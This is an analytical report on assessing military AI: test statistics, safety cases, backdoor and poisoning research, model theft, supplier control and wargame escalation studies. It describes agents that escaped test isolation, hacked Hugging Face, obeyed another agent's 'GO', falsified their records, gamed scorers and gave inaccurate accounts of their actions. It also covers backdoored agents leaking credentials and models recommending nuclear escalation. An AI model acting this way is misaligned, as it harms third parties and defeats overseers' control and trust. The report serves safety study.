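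Their refusal to judge AI against human performance is also too strict for some decisions. They reason that AI fails in ways that are unlike human failures and harder to predict. But a commander who stops using the summariser will still get summaries from analysts, who also miss things, so it matters how many families the analysts would have missed. That comparison cannot settle the question alone, because a model repeats the same blind spot in every brief, on every base, until someone notices, while a careless analyst spoils only his or her own briefs.

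Another objection is that the older methods assume parts whose behaviour engineers can specify. If a valve should open at a certain pressure, engineers can list the ways it might fail, look up how often valves of that type have failed, and trace the consequences. A general-purpose model has no specific part for noticing families in gatehouses, and nobody can specify everything it should do with every report.

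AI companies have an obvious interest in raising this objection, but the Army's safety office raises it too. Mutuel concludes that current safety requirements are probably not adapted to AI and that existing methods of hazard analysis may suit it poorly. STPA helps because engineers can use it without knowing how a model works inside. When the Army applied it to a group of future aircraft and the systems around them, the analysis revealed missing connections between systems. But Mutuel calls the approach an avenue, not a complete solution, and it doesn't establish how often each hazard will occur.

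Khlaaf and Myers West argue that long-established safety principles would rule out many AI systems for military use. If engineers cannot show that a model meets the threshold for a job, the department should not give it that job. That seems right for uses that can kill, because the difficulty of measuring a risk is a poor reason to accept more of it. But this rule makes deployment decisions depend heavily on what tests can show.

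### What a clean test record proves

A test in which nothing goes wrong proves less than it seems to. Let *p* be the chance that the summariser omits civilians in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run this long would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

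Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1%, the same as for refusals. To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

Khlaaf and Myers West offer safety integrity levels as an example of a proper threshold. Engineers use this scale for protective equipment such as emergency shutdown systems. The last column below applies the formula to the scale.

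| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure each time the system is needed | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10% | About 30 |
| 2 | Below 1% | About 300 |
| 3 | Below 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 4 | Below 0.01% | About 30,000 |

If an expert took half an hour to write each case and check the answer, 30,000 cases would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of one person's work. A single failure would raise the number of cases needed to about 47,000. An error rate of one in 10,000 is also not very low for a popular tool. If each of Maven's 100,000 users asked for one such summary a day, about ten a day would be wrong.

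The formula is also valid only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testers can easily produce 30,000 cases by having another model reword 300 reports, but a summariser that makes an error on one version will probably make it on the others. The test may therefore provide little more evidence than 300 trials would.

Strictly, the count starts again whenever conditions change, such as when the supplier releases a new version, the contractor edits the standing instructions, or the enemy starts moving families into depots. A failure rate, like a refusal rate, applies to the whole configuration, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows how much the set-up can matter. After some of its agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more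 than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT.

More trials don't help if a model recognises a test and behaves differently in one. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this with emissions tests, and no number of extra laboratory runs would have revealed it. A model might pick up on an invented village, an unusually tidy set of reports, or a question of a kind that appears only in exams. Thirty thousand clean trials would then show how the model behaves when it recognises a test. (A backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, defeats testing for a similar reason.)

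The behavior of OpenAI's agents is evidence that models can take into account how a test is scored. Some of them found the published description of the test they were in, worked out how a scorer might judge them, and changed their plans accordingly. They expected a check that the scorer didn't have, so some kept working for days after finding an answer that would have passed. Testers can no longer assume that a capable model treats a test like any other task, though this doesn't show that a model will behave well in a test and badly afterwards.

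One remedy is to replace exams with a trial on live reports. The department could run the summariser unseen alongside analysts for some months and compare its summaries with theirs before any commander relies on it. The conditions would be real, and the model would have few clues that it was being tested. The comparison would still miss deaths that nobody reported.

### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

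For agents, there is now evidence of rare failures from outside planned measurements. Three events between July and September 2026 matter most.

The first was the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, with weaker safeguards than it uses in its products. It meant the agents to work separately and offline, but they got onto the internet, communicated with one another, broke into Hugging Face's systems and took a limited amount of private data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

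Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and then joined it. Others declined, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. One agent paused because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation.

An OpenAI team noticed disallowed internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, about a week after the main attack.

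Wijk and colleagues come from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. But they spent only six days at the company and depended on the records it gave them. They also delegated much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, so the exact numbers are less certain than the broad outline.

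For military use, the most worrying detail is that the agents did not give up. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the attack, 93% were among those 198. Military users will unknowingly set impossible tasks, such as finding launchers that have already left the depot. An agent that keeps trying might search an ally's network or a hospital's.

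The break-in is no evidence that a chatbot on GenAI.mil would do anything similar, because OpenAI had told these agents to hack something and had left out protections that its customers get. That should reassure the department less if it buys models with fewer restrictions. The US military has already asked OpenAI for a model that seldom refuses, and a cyber unit might want other restrictions removed as well, which would make its agents more like those in the test.

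The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar problem at the end of July and reported it in August. It had run a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet without permission. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber misuse filters switched off. All the attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real harm, according to its technical paper, as quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026).

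AISI's report shows that the problem isn't confined to one company's models or laboratory. The behaviour was more severe than even AISI's professional testers had anticipated, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* (2026). If an armed force lets an agent practise on a range with a live connection, there is the added risk that a foreign government might trace the activity to a military network and mistake it for a deliberate attack.

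But the runs covered several models and a narrow kind of task, so ten in 122, about 8%, should not be read as a failure rate for military agents, or even for Mythos 5. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) reports that AISI urged caution and that neither model was on sale in the form AISI tested. A clean result would have been just as limited, because with no failures in 122 runs, the true rate could still have been about 2.5%.

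The third event was OpenAI's decision in late September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions.

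Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (2026) reports that the model had improved in other ways, becoming better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. Jain said it was hard to get a model to push through obstacles and also stay within its limits. Armed forces want both, because a unit under attack has little use for an agent that stops at every obstacle, but an agent that never stops may do something its commander had no right to order.

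GPT-6.1 Astra caused no known harm outside OpenAI, and the case is partly encouraging because the company's tests found the fault before release. It also shows that a newer model can be less safe than the one it replaces, so the department should not accept upgrades automatically. Jain did not report how often the fault occurred. OpenAI also set the standard itself, as Khlaaf and Myers West would point out.

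However, these events count against Khlaaf and Myers West's 2025 view that claims about models autonomously undermining safety measures were speculative and impossible to verify. A year later, hundreds of agents had bypassed OpenAI's controls, and some had found ways to falsify parts of their own records. Misalignment should now be listed as a hazard like any other known fault. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026). Estimating the likelihood of such behaviour would also require knowing how many runs passed without incident.

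### What a safety case for a military agent would have to argue

If tests alone cannot show that an agent is safe enough, its developers need a safety case, an argument that combines tests with other evidence. In the traditional sense that Khlaaf and Myers West defend, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment.

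There are now several proposals for applying safety cases to AI. Researchers led by Ibrahim Habli published a general template in March 2025. Khlaaf and Myers West say such work makes arguments easier to verify, but object that it contains no concrete thresholds and leaves "AI advisors" to decide what risk is tolerable. Since the July break-in, OpenAI has set out new controls for its agents, and METR has called for independent investigations of the worst incidents. Together these indicate what a safety case for a military agent would need, though none of them is a finished one.

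An agent might defend an air base's computer network, with permission to disconnect machines it judges to be infected. The main claim might be that the probability of the agent causing a serious accident on this network over the next six months is below a stated figure. That claim is true only if several smaller claims are also true.

The developers must first show that they have found the important hazards. The agent might cut off air traffic controllers' screens while aircraft are landing, follow instructions that an intruder has planted in a file, or pursue the intruder onto someone else's network.

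They must then show that the agent can't exceed its authority even if it tries. OpenAI had tested the isolation of its agents before July, but they escaped by combining flaws that nobody knew about. So the case can't depend on a single barrier or on the agent's good behaviour. It also has to cover where orders come from, because if a message from another agent can count as a "GO", the limits on the agent's authority are only as reliable as the other agent's judgment.

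The next claim is that people will know what the agent has done. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The base would therefore need a record the agent cannot alter and a monitor that does not rely on the agent's account. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but that monitoring had not been running on those tests.

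People must also be able to stop the agent in time. In another incident on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past its network restrictions. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours, according to Mint. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That might be fast enough for a training run, but an agent that can disconnect the controllers' screens in a second needs an automatic limit, such as a list of machines it can never access.

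Dividing the claim this way reduces the testing needed. Suppose the agent tries to leave the network in at most one task in 1,000, at most one attempt in 100 gets past the barriers, and the monitor misses at most one escape in ten. If these failures are independent, an undetected escape happens in at most one task in a million. Showing that directly would take about 3 million trials without a failure. Showing the three parts separately takes roughly 3,000, 300 and 30 such trials, although testers have to stage the escape attempts for the last two.

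The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that the barriers and the monitor fail independently. An agent skilful enough to get past the barriers is probably also better at avoiding the monitor. If the monitor missed every agent that got through, the rate would be one in 100,000, ten times worse. A good safety case includes such objections, which engineers call defeaters, and the evidence that answers them. Here the evidence might come from an outside team that tries to get past both protections at once.

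The case also needs an expiry date and a list of changes that cancel it, starting with a new version of the model. Someone other than the supplier has to choose the figure in the main claim. Under the department's existing practice, a named official would accept the remaining risk. If the developers can't support one of the smaller claims, that official can still approve a narrower agent that recommends disconnecting a machine and leaves a technician to do it.

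## Protecting models from tampering, theft and outside control

Tests can estimate how often a model fails by accident, but that estimate is little help against an opponent who chooses when the model fails. Suppose a model fails to mention civilians in one summary in 10,000. If an enemy arranged these omissions, they might all happen on the same night, whereas accidental ones would be scattered across the year.

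Security means protecting a model against a deliberate opponent. A foreign intelligence agency might corrupt the model before the military receives it, or steal a copy and study its weaknesses. Someone outside the government, including the company that built the model, might also try to control it after delivery. The fear that a supplier could do this was central to the US government's case against Anthropic.

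### Poisoned training data

Developers train models on text from the public web, which anyone can add to, and then on examples that often come from outside contractors. In data poisoning, an attacker slips harmful documents into this material, usually to plant a backdoor that a secret trigger activates. A poisoned model might summarise reports from a depot correctly for a year, then omit every missile launcher when a report contains a certain nickname.

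The 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, drew wide attention to this danger. As *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) recounts, the researchers trained models to be helpful during evaluation but harmful when something in the context, such as the current year, suggested real use. The behaviour survived safety training. But the researchers controlled the training, so the experiment didn't show how much access an outsider would need.

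Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, meant to teach the models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger.

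The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so if success had depended on the percentage of poisoned documents, attacking them would have taken over 5,000. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

The team also poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so that a trigger made the model comply. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

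These results don't show that 250 web pages could corrupt the model on a military network. The leading commercial models are almost certainly much larger than 13 billion parameters. Gibberish is also easy to notice, and a subtler fault, such as omitting launchers, might take more documents to teach. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted during original training would survive the further training that turns a model into an assistant.

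Later clean training disabled a backdoor in one study but not in another. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean safety training deactivated a backdoor planted one stage earlier, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors planted in the original training survived three later stages of clean training, in agents of up to 4 billion parameters. Both studies drew on the same public collection of safety examples. The timing of the attack may explain the difference, or examples of polite refusals may do little to correct an agent that types commands. Either way, a supplier can't assume that ordinary safety training will disable a backdoor.

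Backdoors are also harder to notice in agents because the harm can happen out of sight. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that sent login credentials to an outsider when the system date was in 2026, but gave its user the same reply as it did without that trigger. Filtering the user's requests would not have helped, because the trigger was an ordinary date.

### Finding a backdoor

Investigators who have a model's weights (its trained parameters) can look for a backdoor without guessing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises results from a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct triggers. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models with a more variable backdoor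 that made them write insecure code.

Those results are good for a new technique, but they are weak evidence for approving a military model. The scanner raised no false alarms in 13 tries, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 20%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, the kind an intelligence agency would probably prefer.

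Other methods give investigators partial clues. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method on a public imitation of the 2024 sleeper agents, whose trigger was the word "deployment" between two marks. The method ranked phrases about deployment highest, but none of them set off the hidden behaviour. An investigator would learn the trigger's likely topic but would still have to find its exact form.

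In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors without running the models. But the models were very small, and the method failed when the attacker had trained the model to evade it. Published detection methods generally have this weakness, because a capable attacker can test a backdoor against them before using it.

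It may be easier to catch a backdoor as it activates. In controlled tests on sleeper-agent models, simple programs that read a model's internal activity distinguished imminent misbehaviour from normal operation almost perfectly, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Some worked without information about the trigger. But all such programs must run constantly, and someone must be ready to act on an alarm.

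### Stealing a model

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the supplier's safeguards. A military opponent may find it even more useful to practise against the model. With a copy of the depot analyst's model, for example, an opponent can test many ways of disguising a launcher and use the one that works best.

In 2024, RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, published a scale of five security levels for frontier models. Each level describes the strongest attacker a company could probably stop.

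| Level | Opponent the company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

Foreign intelligence agencies have strong reasons to want a model that helps choose targets, so SL4 or SL5 seems the right standard for it. Public evidence suggests that suppliers are well below that. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 model had "been aligned with RAND SL2". This is Google's own description, and it is more than a year old.

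In *After Mythos*, a more recent but less specific memo from 2026, Rosen and Covino write that most frontier companies' security leaves them open to highly capable state and criminal attackers. If they are right, most of these companies are below SL4 and perhaps below SL3. The memo names no companies and gives no measurements, so its claim is informed opinion.

Known breaches suggest, but don't prove, that AI companies are vulnerable to state agencies. In 2023 a hacker with no known government ties got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Neither case, both reported by AI Frontiers, involved stolen weights. But if a lone hacker can read a company's internal messages, a state agency can probably do more.

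A classified network protects the military's copy of a model and the questions people ask it, but not the supplier's original, which would probably be easier to steal. Someone who breaks into the supplier's systems during training could also alter the model, so weak protection against theft makes tampering easier too.

AI Frontiers considers SL5 too expensive for any single company, partly because isolated networks would slow research and discourage staff. Nobody has published a reliable cost estimate. Rosen and Covino propose a small government-backed trial of secure computing to find out its cost. They also propose voluntary help from the National Security Agency in detecting intruders.

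### What a supplier can do after delivery

A company that rents out a model on its own servers can watch how customers use it, change it overnight or cut off their access. An isolated classified network has no connection to those servers, so a copy of the model has to run inside the network.

The most detailed public account of this arrangement comes from Anthropic's lawsuit in California. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic hands a finished model to the Department of Defense or its main contractor. Cloud providers and the department then test it before anyone uses it in operations. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests, but it responds to the department's feedback.

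Once the model is running, Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the scoring can't block an answer. Anthropic therefore has no technical means of enforcing its contractual ban on certain uses.

Many of these facts come from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, who has a stake in them. But the government did not rebut his account, and it relied on his description of the testing in its own arguments.

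In a memo of 2 March 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". On 17 March he told the court that the company's leaders were reasonably likely to do something like this. A week later, he dropped the claim in his next declaration and discussed only the risk from model updates.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access to its models in national security systems. "Backdoor" here means a secret way into a running system. Her finding doesn't establish that any model is free of hidden behaviour planted during training, which is also called a backdoor.

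The finding also covers only one company and one type of system. Other suppliers may have different arrangements with the department, and the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude has safeguards that detect some harmful uses as they happen and may intervene. In 2025, that version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin's order mentions no sign of malice or negligence.

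Isolation also makes a model's faults harder for its developer to detect. If Claude begins to mistake fuel trucks for launchers on a classified network, Anthropic won't know unless the department reports it. The contractor that writes the model's standing instructions and connects it to databases may also have more influence over its daily behaviour than the company that trained it.

### What a new version could still change

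A supplier that has no access to a deployed model can still change the model that replaces it. Anthropic updates Claude by training a new model that completely replaces the old one, whereas companies patch most software piece by piece. Any of the model's behaviours can therefore change at once. The new version might refuse more requests, be worse at recognising a certain vehicle or contain a backdoor. Anthropic could also stop providing new versions.

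By the summer, the government's argument had narrowed to the risk of a "poisoned" update. Lin found no articulable basis for suspecting that Anthropic would sabotage an update, and noted that many defence technology suppliers could try to add unwanted functions undetected. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the appeals court that upheld Anthropic's exclusion in September applied a different statute and held that using training to build restrictions into Claude counts as manipulating it.

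Both cases concerned Anthropic, but for security it matters more whether the department would notice a poisoned version from any supplier. According to Lin's order, testers give each new model realistic prompts and compare its answers with those of people and with established baselines. This should catch a model that refuses too often or has become less accurate, but it would probably miss a well-made backdoor, because a realistic prompt is unlikely to contain the trigger.

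Lin pointed out that the government's record never discussed why this testing would fail to reveal hidden biases. Research on backdoors provides a reason, but that reason applies equally to OpenAI, Google and xAI. A foreign agency could also poison a supplier's data without the supplier knowing, and the company's loyalty would not protect against that.

### Remedies and their costs

The department has begun to use several suppliers. The analyst can switch to another company's model if one supplier withdraws or delivers a bad version, and can compare two models' answers on important questions. MeriTalk reports that Michael described the replacement of Claude as two-thirds complete in June 2026, with minimal disruption. But that was more than three months after the order to stop using Claude, so a second model is useful in an emergency only if it is already installed and tested.

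Each extra model needs its own instructions, tests and trained users. Each extra supplier is also another possible target. If every supplier had a 2% chance of a serious breach each year, the chance of at least one breach among four would be about 8%. Their models also aren't fully independent, because companies train on much of the same public web and the same poisoned pages could affect several of them.

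Freezing a model version, so that nobody may replace it without the department's approval, stops a supplier from forcing a change and keeps earlier test results relevant for longer. But known faults stay in place, and the model falls behind newer ones. Rosen and Covino cite an estimate that model performance doubles every four months. At that rate, a model frozen for a year would be three doublings behind.

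Freezing a model doesn't remove a backdoor it already has. The backdoor in the *SilentCall* agent was triggered by a date, so the agent could have passed every test in 2025 and begun stealing credentials on 1 January 2026 without anyone changing it.

The government could instead hold a model's weights itself, with the right to keep using and retraining them. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that the department needs to be able to modify and upgrade its AI systems, so it would need that right as well as a copy. Suppliers would probably charge heavily for it, if they agreed at all. The department would also need its own specialists to maintain the model, and would have to protect another set of weights from theft.

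The government avoids most of that negotiation if it uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download. No supplier can withdraw a copy the department already has, and inspectors can examine the weights as closely as they like. But the enemy can download the same model and practise against it. Anyone can also publish an altered copy, as the experiment in *SilentCall* showed, so the department would have to verify where its copy came from. It might also have to accept a weaker model, since companies have little reason to give away their best ones.

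With any of these arrangements, it would be useful for the department to inspect each update before installing it. It could scan the new version's weights, run it beside the old one for some weeks and investigate every difference in their answers. These checks would delay the update, which is a problem when the new version fixes a serious fault. A supplier would also have to let more people handle its weights, which increases the risk of a leak. For now, a clean scan of a frontier model would be only weak evidence that nobody has tampered with it, because researchers have tested the scanners mainly on much smaller models.

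The department can also monitor agents while they run. Software that blocks passwords from leaving the network could stop the theft in *SilentCall* even if no one knew the trigger. It would not detect a launcher missing from a summary, so the analyst at the depot would still have to check the images.

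## How models behave in simulated crises

The question of whether the vehicles around the depot are missile launchers has a correct answer, which someone may eventually learn. Suppose they are launchers, belong to a nuclear-armed neighbour and have begun moving toward the border. The government must decide whether to bomb them, send a warning or wait. A model will recommend a response within seconds, but testers have no correct answer to compare it with.

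Even in hindsight, it may be impossible to tell whether a model's advice was right. If a government waits and its neighbour attacks, nobody can observe what would have happened after a strike. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, point out that decisions in international affairs often have no objectively correct answer, unlike questions in a maths exam. The decision may also be irreversible, since a government can withdraw a warning but cannot undo a missile strike. Bad advice can also seem as convincing as good advice, especially to a hurried reader who already tends to trust the model.

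Researchers therefore measure a model's tendencies by testing what it recommends across many invented crises and which changes to the question alter its recommendation.

### How a language-model wargame works

In a wargame, players take the roles of governments or commanders in an invented conflict, and umpires work out the results of their moves. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues replaced all the players with language models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes how the game worked.

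Eight copies of one model each played a country with its own history and aims. On each of 14 simulated days, every copy received a description of the state of the world and chose from 27 actions, which ranged from negotiating to launching a nuclear attack. A language model then summarised the results, and the next day began from that summary. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations and ran each combination ten times.

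Every action had an escalation score, from −2 for actions such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. A high average can therefore come from constant aggression or from a single nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, none had de-escalated by the end, and the jumps in their scores followed no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human feedback, escalated the most.

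In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had them write out a discussion among the players or just state each team's moves. The models failed to reproduce the effects of players' backgrounds and personal preferences.

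In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava and colleagues had five models write their advice in sentences, as real advisers do. Such answers are harder to count than choices from a menu of actions. The answers differed far more than rephrasing of the same advice would explain, and GPT-4 was the least consistent. Models were more consistent when they responded to a specific incident than when they advised on the crisis as a whole, perhaps because an incident leaves fewer reasonable choices.

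Suppliers have since replaced all these models, but later ones have been inconsistent too.

### What newer models recommend

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research organisation in Washington, has worked with Scale AI to build two benchmarks that test the advice models give in crises. Scale AI has also sold test sets to the Department of Defense, so it benefits if buyers think such tests are necessary.

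In the 2025 benchmark, Jensen and colleagues asked seven models 66,473 questions based on 400 scenarios. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the small Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models often gave less aggressive advice to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

The second benchmark, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), covers nuclear policy with 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. The prompts vary which country the model is advising, and some include extra sentences that raise the pressure. Eight models answered each of the 9,514 prompts five times, with the options in random order.

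In the escalation scenarios, each model chose among doing nothing, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force and using nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear force in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. Individual models chose to threaten nuclear force in 8% to 22% of their answers. The same model often gave different answers to the same prompt.

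| Model | All five answers the same (%) | Nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72 | 13 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47 | 21 |
| Qwen3 | 37 | 27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36 | 20 |
| GLM-4.7 | 31 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | 42 |
| All models | 43 | 24 |

For about a quarter of the prompts, the models offered a nuclear option in some runs but not in others, so the advice a government saw would depend on which run it read. Consistency alone is not reassuring, because Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

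A model that is restrained in one kind of decision may not be in another. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the seven other models. Biases can also change between tests. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, the lowest figure for any country. In the 2025 benchmark, the United States had been among the countries that got the more aggressive advice. The two benchmarks used different models and choices, so a buyer can't assume that a known bias will carry over to another model or kind of question.

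Some of the differences between countries may reflect their actual nuclear policies. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and models sometimes cited China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues don't call these differences biases, since they have no neutral standard for comparison.

### Kenneth Payne's nuclear crises

Single questions can't show how a model reacts to an opponent who reacts to it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers. They played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself.

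On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose its actual move. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores. Occasionally the program replaced a move with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only the side whose move had been replaced knew it was accidental.

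The table shows the percentage of each model's games in which it reached a given level. Each percentage is out of 14 games, with a game against itself counted twice because the model plays both sides.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher (%) | Strategic nuclear threat or higher (%) | All-out nuclear war (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 29 | 7 |
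| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. News reports widely repeated this figure, but it may overstate how often the models fired nuclear weapons. Payne's ladder ranks a threat to attack the enemy's homeland above the use of smaller nuclear weapons on the battlefield, so a game in which a player only made that threat would still count toward the 95%.

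Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, but both times it had chosen a lower level and the accident rule raised it to all-out war. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents and objects that Payne's totals include them. Accidents affected about 7% of all moves, too few to explain most of the escalation directly. But opponents might have mistaken accidents for deliberate attacks and escalated in response, so the indirect effect could be larger.

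GPT-5.2's behaviour also changed with the type of game. In games without a deadline, it reached the tactical level in one case out of six and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it always reached that level and won 75% of its games against them. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained may become aggressive when time is short. That may be right, but the games with deadlines also had different stories, and he acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

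Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a minor one to surrender, and no model chose any of them in about 650 moves. This is the most troubling result, and it doesn't depend on the accident rule. A losing model sometimes reduced its violence, but without conceding anything. Governments often end crises by giving something up, so an adviser that never suggests a concession leaves out an option that leaders need to hear.

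### Whether the model or the game causes the escalation

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a border crisis between two countries run by AI models. The models wrote their own moves and set their own aims, and they avoided war, although the researchers had expected escalation. They avoided it again after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

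League and Dawson suggest that the models escalated in Payne's games because he gave them an objective. They don't claim to have proved this, because they ran each version only a few times and their games, unlike Payne's, both allowed free-form moves and set no goals. Payne's prompts give the idea some support. One scenario included the line "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude cited it when explaining why it had to press its advantage.

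In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie (2026) blame training texts for models' failure to de-escalate. They argue that the best-known writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, with much less on how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts stay out of the training data.

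Neither explanation can be complete, because models with the same instructions behave very differently. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same decision 30 times. The model advised the only country with nuclear weapons in the last round of a game. The country's leaders expected it to win, and a launch guaranteed victory. When the prompt was in English and the two sides were level, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched and GPT-5.2 always did. Both had the same objective and had probably been trained on many of the same books about strategy, so how their suppliers trained them must also matter.

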